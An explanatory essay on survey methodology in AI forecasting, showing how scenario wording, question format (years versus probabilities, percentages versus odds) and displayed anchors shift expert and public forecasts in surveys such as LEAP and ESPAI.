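# How the wording of AI capability scenarios shapes the forecasts people give

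## Capability scenarios and the forecasts built on them

A capability scenario, or vignette, is a short written description of what AI systems can do at a stated date. Researchers show these scenarios to AI scientists, economists, practised forecasters and members of the public. They ask how likely the scenario is, or they ask respondents to assume it and say what would follow for growth, jobs or safety. Forecasts that rest on such an assumption are conditional. An unconditional forecast takes into account every way the future might go, weighted by how likely the respondent thinks each one is. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, illustrates the difference with an election. Whether the Democrats will win the next election is an ordinary forecasting question, while how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash is a conditional one.

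Surveys use scenarios because a plain forecast of AI's effects combines two forecasts. To predict US economic growth in 2050, a respondent has to guess both how capable AI will become and how that capability will affect the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describe such predictions as unavoidably joint forecasts of capability and of diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. Two economists might both predict growth of 2.5% a year for different reasons. One thinks AI will stall near its present level. The other expects machines that outdo people at most work, but also expects regulation and slow-moving firms to limit their use. They would give a government quite different advice, but nobody could tell that from their growth forecasts alone. A survey can reveal the difference by asking both to assume the same level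 of AI capability.

Some AI scenarios are not designed to elicit forecasts. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help policymakers plan, has a "Take-Off" scenario with substantial economic growth, widespread displacement of workers and misaligned systems that pose severe risks. Planners can use it to rehearse their responses, but it would be useless for learning how much displacement an expert expects from advanced AI, because it already assumes that displacement is widespread.

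### Slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030

The first survey round, or wave, of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) included three scenarios for the end of 2030 that describe AI capabilities separately from their consequences. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 AI industry employees, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the US public. Panelists answer five or six questions roughly once a month, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three waves.

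Each scenario runs to a few paragraphs of continuous prose and covers research, problem-solving, creativity, agency (carrying out errands and projects on someone's behalf) and robotics. In condensed form:

| Domain | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student; breakthroughs still come from human-run laboratories | Autonomous laboratories with human assistants make quick but incremental advances, for instance in solar cells | Autonomous researchers compress years of work into months, weeks or days and produce game-changing technologies |
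| Problem-solving | AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours, and resolves most customer complaints | AI handles almost all freelance software jobs of up to 5 days, and could replace nearly all of a customer service team | No human freelancer outperforms AI at software; the same holds for customer service, paralegal and administrative work |
| Creativity | Respectable short stories; a 3-minute song as good as a major label's release | A long novel that a mainstream publisher would take with normal editing; a song equal to the best current ones | A novel of Pulitzer or Booker calibre; an album worthy of the top Grammy |
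| Agency | Well-defined assistant's tasks of up to an hour; planning and booking a week's family holiday | Rebooking that holiday when weather or delays intervene; operational projects lasting several days | One agent films, sells and markets its own novel while others run the publisher and the studio |
| Robotics | In some homes robots make coffee and load dishwashers, slowly and with occasional help; no car can drive itself everywhere | Robots do these chores in any US home at human speed, unaided; robo-taxis go anywhere a human driver can | Robots do them in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing; robo-taxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

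The instructions matter as much as the examples. Murphy and colleagues tell respondents to consider what AI can do rather than how widely people use it, because regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep capable systems out of use. A capability counts as achieved once some AI system can perform it cheaply and reliably. Cheaply means that the computation costs no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary for the same working time. The standard for reliability depends on the context, but is typically that the system is at least as dependable as people who do the task for a living.

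Progress may well be uneven across capabilities, so respondents are instructed to pick the scenario that fits best overall, but they receive no weights for doing so. A 2030 with superb software agents and clumsy robots might look moderate to someone who thinks mainly about offices, and slow to someone who thinks about kitchens and warehouses. Respondents must also fit every possible 2030 into one of the scenarios. One in which AI had hardly advanced since 2025 would count as slow progress, although *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the slow scenario's text far too aggressive for a baseline.

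LEAP participants estimated what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 28% for the slow scenario and 23% for the rapid one. The institute first reported these figures as probabilities and then, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), reworded them as expected shares of the panel.

Karger and colleagues reused the three scenarios in an economics survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. They contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals and 25 AI policy professionals. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average and was much more work than a LEAP wave. Respondents forecast GDP growth, productivity, labour force participation, wealth inequality and other quantities for 2030 and 2050, unconditionally and then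 under each scenario. They also estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match.

On average, the economists gave 38.6% to slow progress, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid. Superforecasters gave more to slow progress (45.0%) and less to rapid (12.6%), while the public gave rapid 18.1%. Individual answers varied widely. Among the AI experts, the middle half of answers for the slow scenario ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

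Forecasts of several other outcomes now depend on these short scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a LEAP wave from May and June 2026 in which panelists forecast catastrophe, cybercrime and democratic backsliding under the slow and rapid scenarios. The median expert gave a 2% probability under slow progress, and 10% under rapid progress, that by 2100 an AI-related event would kill more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. Expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 were $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. The next wave, covered in the Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, similarly tied forecasts of life expectancy, economic growth and life satisfaction to levels of AI progress.

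### How the parts add up

The law of total probability connects the scenario probabilities with the conditional forecasts:

P(outcome) = Σ P(scenario) × P(outcome given scenario)

The sum runs over all the scenarios, so they must not overlap and must together cover every possibility. In principle, the best-match instruction ensures this by assigning each possible 2030 to one of the three scenarios.

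Take an invented respondent who is forecasting whether US unemployment will pass 10% before 2035:

| Scenario | Probability of scenario | Chance of high unemployment in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | 45% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Rapid | 15% | 40% | 6.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 12.5% |

The unconditional forecast is 12.5%. Nearly half of it comes from the rapid scenario, which the respondent considers the least likely of the three, so a small difference in how people read that scenario's description can shift the forecast a lot.

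The same sum works for averages, such as expected GDP growth, but not for medians, which are mostly what Karger and colleagues asked for. A respondent's median is the value they think the outcome is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. The unconditional median only has to lie between the lowest and highest conditional medians. Karger and colleagues checked each person's answers for coherence. Scenario probabilities had to sum to one, and conditional forecasts could not contradict unconditional ones. They wrote to respondents whose answers were flagged and let them revise.

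### Where wording enters

Wording affects the probability that respondents give a scenario, and a careful reader will rightly consider a more demanding scenario less likely. Suppose an editor makes the rapid scenario less demanding, so that some futures the invented respondent had counted as moderate now count as rapid. Say these borderline futures have a combined probability of 10% and a 20% chance of high unemployment. The probability of the rapid scenario rises from 15% to 25%, but the chance of high unemployment given rapid progress falls from 40% to 32%, because the scenario now includes milder futures. The probability of moderate progress falls to 35%, with a chance of high unemployment of about 7%. The overall chance of high unemployment is still 12.5%.

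Both published numbers for the rapid scenario have therefore changed, although the respondent's view of the future has not. Someone who compared 15% in one survey with 25% in another without comparing the scenario texts would report that opinion had shifted.

A less careful respondent might raise the probability of the rapid scenario to 25%, lower that of the moderate one to 35%, and leave the conditional forecasts of high unemployment at 5%, 10% and 40%. The overall forecast would then rise by three percentage points to 15.5% because the definition of rapid progress changed, even though the true chance of high unemployment cannot depend on how a survey defines rapid progress.

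Wording matters again when respondents have to assume that a scenario has happened, because no text describes a whole world. The three LEAP scenarios do not specify how many firms use the systems, what governments have done about them or what happens after 2030, so respondents have to fill in these details themselves. For a 2050 forecast, that includes twenty years of events after the scenario ends. The two halves of the formula, the scenario's probability and the forecast that assumes it, may also cover different futures. The probability of the rapid scenario covers every future that matches it best, including those in which AI has gone far beyond it. But a respondent told to assume rapid progress may picture only the world the text describes, with its prize-winning novels and plumbing robots, and forecast from there.

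In a pilot by METR (2025), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, respondents interpreted the same scenario differently. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters to assume a threefold acceleration of AI progress. The pilot defined this carefully, as a two-year period before 2029 with as much relative growth in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, as the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. The specialists generally took this to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most kinds of valuable work at least as well as people. The superforecasters were split on whether it did.

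The two groups then gave very different forecasts of extreme events, such as global energy consumption halving or doubling within a year. Without the condition, the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5% and the experts' were all above 18%, and assuming the acceleration did not close the gap. Different pictures of the assumed world cannot explain the whole gap, because the superforecasters also doubted that AGI would cause such events, citing technical and physical barriers and human intervention. METR treats the numbers as only suggestive because the study had 18 participants. The written explanations are more informative here, since they show that people who read the same condition reasoned from different pictures of the world.

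A central conclusion of Karger and colleagues' survey of economists is that experts disagree about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they hold different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will come. The calculation behind this conclusion treats the rapid scenario as one fixed world. If two economists read the scenario and imagine different levels of capability, the resulting difference in their forecasts counts as a disagreement about economics, though part of it is a disagreement about what they have been told to assume.

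### Wording effects and differences of belief

A wording effect is a difference in answers caused by how researchers word a question, not by a difference in what respondents believe. It doesn't always involve a mistake. The invented respondent who moved from 15% to 25% answered two different questions correctly, though the one whose unemployment forecast rose to 15.5% did make a mistake.

Disagreements about AI also reflect real differences of belief. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field published by RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that ambiguous definitions cause some, but not all, of the disagreement over when AGI will arrive. Framing can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. Yet people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data,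 often reach very different conclusions.

Researchers cannot separate respondents' beliefs from the effect of the wording if a survey uses only one version of a question. The economists' average of 14% for rapid progress reflects both, because every respondent read the text before answering. A larger sample would even out individual differences but not the effect of the wording, which influences every new respondent too. Comparing the 14% with LEAP's 23% doesn't isolate that effect either, because different people gave those answers, in different months, to questions that differed in form. Researchers do sometimes detect gross misreadings. Murphy and colleagues, for example, dropped a question about AI tutoring in schools from their analysis because so many respondents had misinterpreted it. But if the wording shifted everyone's forecast by five points, researchers could not detect the shift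 from the answers.

To find an effect of that size, researchers need a split-ballot experiment, which randomly assigns respondents to different versions of the question. The groups then differ in their beliefs only by chance, so if their average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording must be the cause. For scenarios, researchers can also use the formula as a check. They can have two groups read different versions of the rapid scenario and then forecast the same outcome unconditionally. The groups' scenario probabilities and conditional forecasts can reasonably differ, but their unconditional forecasts should agree.

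## The same milestone asked about in different ways

Some of the clearest measurements of wording effects in AI forecasting come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs it among researchers who have published at leading AI venues. Its organisers suspected that wording would matter, so they ran split-ballot experiments within the survey, writing several versions of many questions and randomly assigning respondents to them. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, the largest so far, with 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers a further round, held in December 2024.

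### Every task or every occupation

One experiment concerns the point at which machines outdo people at everything. Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could do the whole job without help, better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

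Read literally, the definitions should produce similar dates. A job consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would beat them at every job too. They might also take over every job while people remained better at some task that nobody does for a living. Full automation should therefore come at the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier. In each of the first three rounds, respondents put it more than sixty years later. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches 50%:

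| Round | Respondents in total | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered the tasks question and 774 answered the occupations question. The forecasts were closer together at low probabilities, with a 10% chance of reaching the tasks milestone by 2027 and the occupations milestone by 2037.

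The apparent trend also depends on which question is asked. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date barely changed on the tasks question but moved 28 years later on the occupations question, which made researchers seem more sceptical. Both dates then moved earlier in 2023, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations.

The dates for occupations are volatile partly because of how Grace and colleagues calculate them. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's three points, average the resulting curves and find the year in which the average crosses 50%. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for set dates, and for occupations the latest of these was 50 years away, in 2073, so their curves are extrapolated beyond that year. Every fitted curve also eventually approaches 100%, so even a respondent who thinks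 full automation will never happen gets a date for it.

The gap does not depend on the curves, though. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data, gives the answers as respondents entered them. The medians are:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
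| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

At least half of the researchers who gave a probability that all occupations could be automated within ten years put it at zero. Among others drawn at random from the same pool and asked about tasks instead, the median answer was 10%.

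### Why the dates might differ

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations and say they do not know which is right. Their published results weaken some of these explanations.

Only the tasks question came with the assumption that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The forecast for tasks is therefore conditional. The forecast for occupations is unconditional, and has to allow for wars, pandemics and anything else that might halt research. That would push the occupations date back, but it would take a great deal of expected disruption to push it back this far. Suppose that the two milestones are really the same event. Then the following must hold:

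P(milestone) ≥ P(no disruption) × P(milestone given no disruption)

The mean probability within ten years was 18.3% for tasks and 6.0% for occupations. If these were one person's answers, the chance of no disruption could be at most 6.0 ÷ 18.3, or about 33%. That person would have to see at least a two-thirds chance of a disruption within ten years severe enough to hold AI back. The twenty-year means are 34.7% and 12.3%, which imply at least a 65% chance of disruption, so nearly all of the risk would have to fall in the first decade. It is hard to believe that AI researchers expected this. A more ordinary 10% chance of disruption would lower the ten-year figure for tasks from 18.3% to no less than about 16.5%, so the proviso can explain only a small part of the gap.

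Another possibility is that respondents considered physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Grace and colleagues mention this based on their experience testing the questions. Other answers in the survey count against it as the main cause. Respondents also dated 39 specific tasks, and the combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, long before 2116. Those who received the occupations question also had to name an existing job they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49) and the arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). If respondents had expected physical work to cause the delay, they would presumably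 have named plumbers and carpenters more often. However, computer scientists may think first of their own profession or overestimate its difficulty.

Respondents may also have forecast when firms would actually replace their workers, despite the instruction about feasibility. Even Sarma and colleagues make this mistake in their review of the field, where they describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, although the definition excludes deployment. The milestone's name may cause the confusion, since "full automation of labor" sounds like an economy in which nobody works, rather than a property of a machine, as "high-level machine intelligence" does.

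However, if respondents had generally forecast adoption, their forecasts would have been later for every occupation, and they were not. Before the question about all occupations, the same respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers under the same definition. Among those who gave probabilities for set dates, the median chance that retail sales would be fully automatable by 2043 was 50%, compared with 2% for all occupations. Adoption can explain this gap only if respondents expected much longer delays in some occupations than in retail. That is possible, since surgeons, unlike shop assistants, have licensing bodies.

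The earlier questions make the contrast between 50% and 2% easier to explain. The date for all occupations is the date for the slowest one, and these respondents had just been told to think of a very slow one. The tasks group had no similar prompt to look for the hardest task, so they may have pictured typical tasks and added a margin. There is weak evidence for this in the combined forecast, which put machines that beat people at every task 24 years away but the solution of a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away. The evidence is weak because largely different people gave the two forecasts, and because a respondent could reasonably exclude from "every task" problems that had also defeated human mathematicians.

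The answers may also be consistent, if respondents took "task" to mean something smaller than Grace and colleagues intended. In ordinary speech, a task has a clear beginning and end, like folding laundry or building a payment site. A job also involves noticing what needs doing, choosing between conflicting demands and answering for the result. A respondent could coherently expect machines to outperform people at every well-specified task decades before they could run a hospital department. The survey's text does not support this distinction, because its definition of full automation refers to an occupation as "the task" that machines would carry out, but respondents may well not have read it that closely. The narrow reading of "task" and the effect of the preceding questions fit the answers better than the other explanations do, and both could easily have contributed.

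The two versions differ in the name of the milestone, the word "task" or "occupation", the proviso about science and the questions that come before. Random assignment shows only the combined effect of these differences, so researchers would have to vary them independently to find out what each contributes. Testing every combination of the noun, the proviso and the preceding questions would take eight versions. The 2,488 people who answered in 2023 would have made eight groups of about 310, which is more than the 250 or so who judged each of the 39 specific tasks. Giving some respondents both questions would also help. Those who thought of a task as something small could then explain why their dates differed, and those who had been inconsistent could revise their dates.

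### Combining the two answers

AI Impacts had always published the two forecasts separately. Adamczewski's reanalysis, which AI Impacts also published, treats them as two framings of one question and pools the answers. More people had received the tasks question, so Adamczewski resampled the occupations answers to give both questions equal weight. The pooled forecast is a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

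The argument for pooling is mainly about how people use the results. Adamczewski argues that if readers are going to remember one number, it should reflect both questions. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the much later date for occupations. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), the organisers' early announcement of the previous round, similarly led with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence in 37 years and noted that this left out the answers about occupations.

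Giving the two wordings equal weight in a pooled forecast makes sense if they describe the same event equally well. But if many people who answered about occupations were forecasting adoption, the pooled date mixes forecasts of two different events. The pooled date of 2073 also reflects the views of few respondents. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that respondents' curves gave to full automation by 2080 and by 2100, they formed two clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%.

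Some of the difference between the pooled forecast and the original ones comes from how the respondents' probabilities are combined. Grace and colleagues average the probabilities for each year, whereas Adamczewski takes the median. With averaging, the forecast reaches 80% in 2110 for tasks and in 2843 for occupations. The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either, which a simple mixture of the two could not do. Adamczewski says that using the median changes the numbers a lot, and has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

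Adamczewski also points out that the published date of 2047 already combines two very different sets of answers, because respondents answered the tasks question in two formats. This is a reply to anyone who thinks that answers to differently worded questions should be kept separate.

### Naming a year or giving a probability

In the fixed-years format, respondents give the probability that a milestone will be reached by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, but 10, 20 and 40 for high-level machine intelligence. In the fixed-probabilities format, they give the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having been reached. ESPAI randomly assigns half of its respondents to each format and keeps them in it throughout to avoid confusion.

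The format should make no difference to someone with coherent beliefs. Such a person's forecast is a single curve, F(t), the probability that the milestone becomes feasible within t years, which can rise with time but never fall. Fixed-years respondents are given t and report F(t), while fixed-probabilities respondents are given F(t) and report t. If the curve passes through 50% at 20 years, the respondent should answer "50%" when asked about 20 years and "20 years" when asked about a 50% chance. Respondents have different curves, but because the formats are assigned at random, the two groups' curves should be about the same on average.

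In 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities group, which named years, and after 34 years in the fixed-years group, which gave probabilities. The unprocessed answers also differed by a factor of two. The median answers in the fixed-probabilities group were 5 years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. In the fixed-years group, they were 10% within 10 years and 50% within 40 years. The fixed-years format had also produced later forecasts in the earlier rounds. For full automation of labor, the unprocessed answers differed in the same direction but by less. The median answer was 40 years for a 10% chance in the fixed-probabilities group, and 10% within 50 years in the fixed-years group.

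The question about retail salespeople allows a comparison without curves or averages. Anyone whose 50% date is 2043 or earlier should also give 2043 a probability of at least 50%, so the share of such people should be the same in both groups. Adamczewski's percentiles imply that about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group named 2043 or an earlier year as their 50% date. In the fixed-years group, between half and three-quarters gave 2043 a probability of 50% or higher. A noticeable part of the sample would thus have landed on the other side of 50% if asked in the other format.

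Grace and colleagues do not explain the effect. A few extreme answers cannot be the cause, because the medians differ as well as the averages. The median answers are nearly all round numbers (5, 20 and 50 years in one format, 10%, 30% and 50% in the other), which suggests that people without a worked-out curve may pick a convenient number of years when asked for years and a convenient percentage when asked for percentages. Those two answers need not agree. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on these questions "undefined or unstable", instead of saying that the experts disagree.

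AI Impacts deals with the gap by weighting both formats equally. Its headline date of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence therefore combines the forecasts of two groups, one reaching 50% in 2040 and the other in 2057. A survey that used only one format could have reported either year as the view of AI researchers. The combined date is still useful for tracking opinion over time, as long as the mix of formats stays the same. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years, and in 2023 even the format that produced later dates gave only 34, so the shift toward earlier dates was too large for the format to explain.

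It is not known which format gives more accurate forecasts, but some outcomes are now available to help decide. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in the December 2024 round, the median estimate for AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems. If the usual pattern held for this question, the people who named years came closer than those who gave probabilities. But when progress is faster than nearly everyone expected, any wording that produces earlier forecasts will look more accurate, and one milestone is little evidence of how the formats would do on others.

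### Percentages and odds

Answers to ESPAI's questions about human extinction seem much less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes three versions, which the organisers assigned at random. One concerns the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another covers only catastrophes that result from people's inability to control advanced AI systems, and the third covers only the next 100 years. In 2023 every version had a median of 5% or 10%. A separate question, about extremely bad long-run outcomes such as extinction, had a median of 5%. AI Impacts concludes that the typical researcher sees a risk of at least 5%, and that this holds across the variations in the question.

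A less comfortable possible explanation for the stability is that respondents may have used 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about". They would then give much the same number whatever the exact event, even though a risk over the next century cannot be greater than the risk over all time, and a risk from one cause cannot be greater than the risk from all causes. All three versions also ask for a percentage, which could matter a good deal.

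The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it varied that feature. Alongside its forecasting tournament on existential risk, whose results came out in 2023, it surveyed members of the public about the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds in the form "1 in X". The first median is about 750,000 times the second, too large a gap to be plausibly explained by a difference in beliefs between the two groups.

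The people who answered with odds also saw the probabilities of some unlikely events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Both the format and these examples could have lowered the answers. Odds make very small probabilities easy to express, whereas a percentage invites whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. The examples introduce the idea that a real danger can have a probability far below 1%, and they may also act as anchors. Someone who thinks extinction is much less likely than death by lightning has to give a number well below 1 in 300,000, and the median answer was fifty times smaller than the lightning figure. The survey cannot show how much of the effect came from the format and how much from the examples. To find out, researchers would need two more groups, one that sees the examples and answers with a percentage, and one that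 answers with odds without seeing any examples.

The result casts doubt on ESPAI's 5%, and AI Impacts has responded to it. It argues that rounding cannot explain a median of 5%, because people who believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many researchers gave higher answers, such as 10% or 50%, which are very unlikely to be attempts to express one in a million. The effect has been seen only once, as far as AI Impacts knows, and even if it is real, the answers given as odds might not be more reliable. Finally, if thinking harder about small probabilities brought people down to one in several million, AI Impacts would expect lower answers from researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those researchers gave similar or slightly higher probabilities than those who had not.

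The argument about rounding is sound, but it does not address anchoring. A person with no settled view could write 5% on a percentage scale and 1 in a million after reading about lightning, and neither answer would be a rounded version of the other. The comparison between researchers who had thought more and less about the subject suggests that prior thought does not lower answers given as percentages. Since all of them answered that way, it cannot show what they would have said if they had seen the examples and answered with odds. AI Impacts is more convincing when it questions which answers to believe. A median of 1 in 15 million is so sensitive to the framing that it is no better a measure of what the public thinks than 5% is.

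It is uncertain whether the effect would be as large among specialists. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, expected it to be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views on the risks that the format was less likely to change, and because superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than the public is. Both reasons are plausible, and a 750,000-fold effect would be very surprising in either group. But expertise in AI doesn't guarantee consistent answers. ESPAI's respondents had all published at leading AI venues, yet their median estimate of the time until there is a 50% chance that machines outperform people at every task was 20 years in one format and 40 in the other.

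## Concrete examples inside a scenario

LEAP describes rapid progress through examples, such as a Pulitzer-calibre novel and a robot that fixes the plumbing, rather than in a single sentence about AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work. Examples help respondents picture roughly the same level of ability, but they can also change how likely the scenario seems. Some of that change is reasonable, because a new example can alter what the scenario means. The rest comes from habits of judgment that psychologists have studied since the 1970s, some of which make a scenario seem more likely and others less likely.

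### Requirements or illustrations

A hypothetical respondent might give AI a 30% chance of being able to write a prize-calibre novel by the end of 2030, a 70% chance of also being able to turn the book into a good film if it can write the novel, and a 50% chance of being able to run a publishing house if it can do both. If the respondent treats all three abilities as requirements, they should put the probability of AI having all three at 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 10.5%. Each further requirement lowers this figure or leaves it unchanged.

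Under the best-match instruction in LEAP and the economists' survey, by contrast, a future can match the rapid scenario best even if no AI can write a prize-worthy novel, so the novel only illustrates a general level of ability. Replacing the novel with an example of about the same difficulty should not change the probability, but an easier example can legitimately raise it.

Karger and colleagues left less room for interpretation in a separate question about household robots. It listed five chores: filling and emptying the dishwasher, doing the laundry, unloading groceries, cooking basic meals and vacuuming. Respondents estimated the probability that, at the end of 2030, the median member of an expert panel would agree that a single robot on the market could do at least four of them as well as the median person, succeeding more than 99% of the time. The rapid scenario has no such rule for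 combining its examples, so two careful readers can give the novel different weight without either being wrong.

### Anchoring

Seeing a number before answering can pull people's estimates towards it, even when they know the number is arbitrary. The classic demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). Participants watched the experimenters spin a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

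Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), introduced an index of its size:

Anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The wheel of fortune experiment gives an index of 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average index of 0.49 across 15 quantities.

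Anchoring has replicated very well. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 participants in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the ten effects that replicated consistently. Their mean estimates imply the index in the last column:

| Quantity | Low anchor | High anchor | Estimate after low anchor | Estimate after high anchor | Index |
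|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 100 | 50,000 | 3,200 | 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 | 5 million | 1.03 million | 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 2,000 | 45,500 | 11,800 | 34,500 | 0.52 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 1,500 | 6,000 | 2,850 | 3,990 | 0.25 |

Klein and colleagues made one change from the original, which was to present the anchors as facts. Participants read either that Chicago has more than 200,000 people or that it has fewer than 5 million. Both statements are true, but a reader could reasonably take the number as a hint that the answer is not very far from it. Some of the effect may therefore be sensible inference rather than bias, and the same may be true of the effect of figures in a forecasting survey.

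It is less clear how anchoring would apply to an example such as a Pulitzer-calibre novel. In these experiments the anchor was a number on the same scale as the answer, but a novel is not a number and the answer is a probability. The rapid scenario contains a few figures, such as robo-taxis that are 99.9% safer than human drivers, but they are not estimates of the scenario's probability. However, the economists' survey also displayed numbers that come very close to being such estimates.

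### The earlier panel's averages

Before they gave their scenario probabilities, respondents in the economists' survey read some preliminary results from LEAP. They learned that 361 experts, questioned in June 2025, had on average expected 29.8% of panelists to choose slow progress as the best description of 2030, 47.9% to choose moderate progress and 22.3% to choose rapid progress. The table compares those figures with the average answers that Karger and colleagues then received:

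| | Displayed | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 29.8% | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Moderate | 47.9% | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | 22.3% | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

This table doesn't show whether the displayed figures influenced respondents, because nobody knows what they would have answered without them. The economists' 47.4% for moderate progress is almost the same as the displayed 47.9%, but they could have given that answer anyway. Every group gave rapid progress much less than the displayed 22.3%, though the figure may still have affected their answers.

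Suppose that each answer is a weighted average of the respondent's own view and the displayed figure:

Answer = (1 − w) × own view + w × displayed figure

If w is 0 the display had no influence, and if w is 0.5 it counted for as much as the respondent's own view. For any value of w, the economists' averages imply what they would have said without the display:

| | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
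| Slow | 38.6% | 41.5% | 47.4% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 47.2% | 46.9% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 11.2% | 5.7% |

All three columns are believable sets of opinions that fit the published results exactly. The averages rule out only values of w above about 0.63, which would imply a negative probability for rapid progress. The data are therefore compatible with no anchoring at all and with an index of 0.49, the average in Jacowitz and Kahneman's study. The match on moderate progress doesn't help estimate w, because the economists' own view comes out at about 47% whatever w is.

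People may also have had good reasons to be influenced by the display. The opinions of 361 experts are evidence, and someone who knows little about AI should probably give them some weight. Respondents also had a reason to depart from the displayed figures. Those figures were expected shares of a panel, but the survey asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. A person who fully agreed with the earlier experts could consistently give rapid progress less than 22.3%, because a scenario can win a fifth of the votes without coming first.

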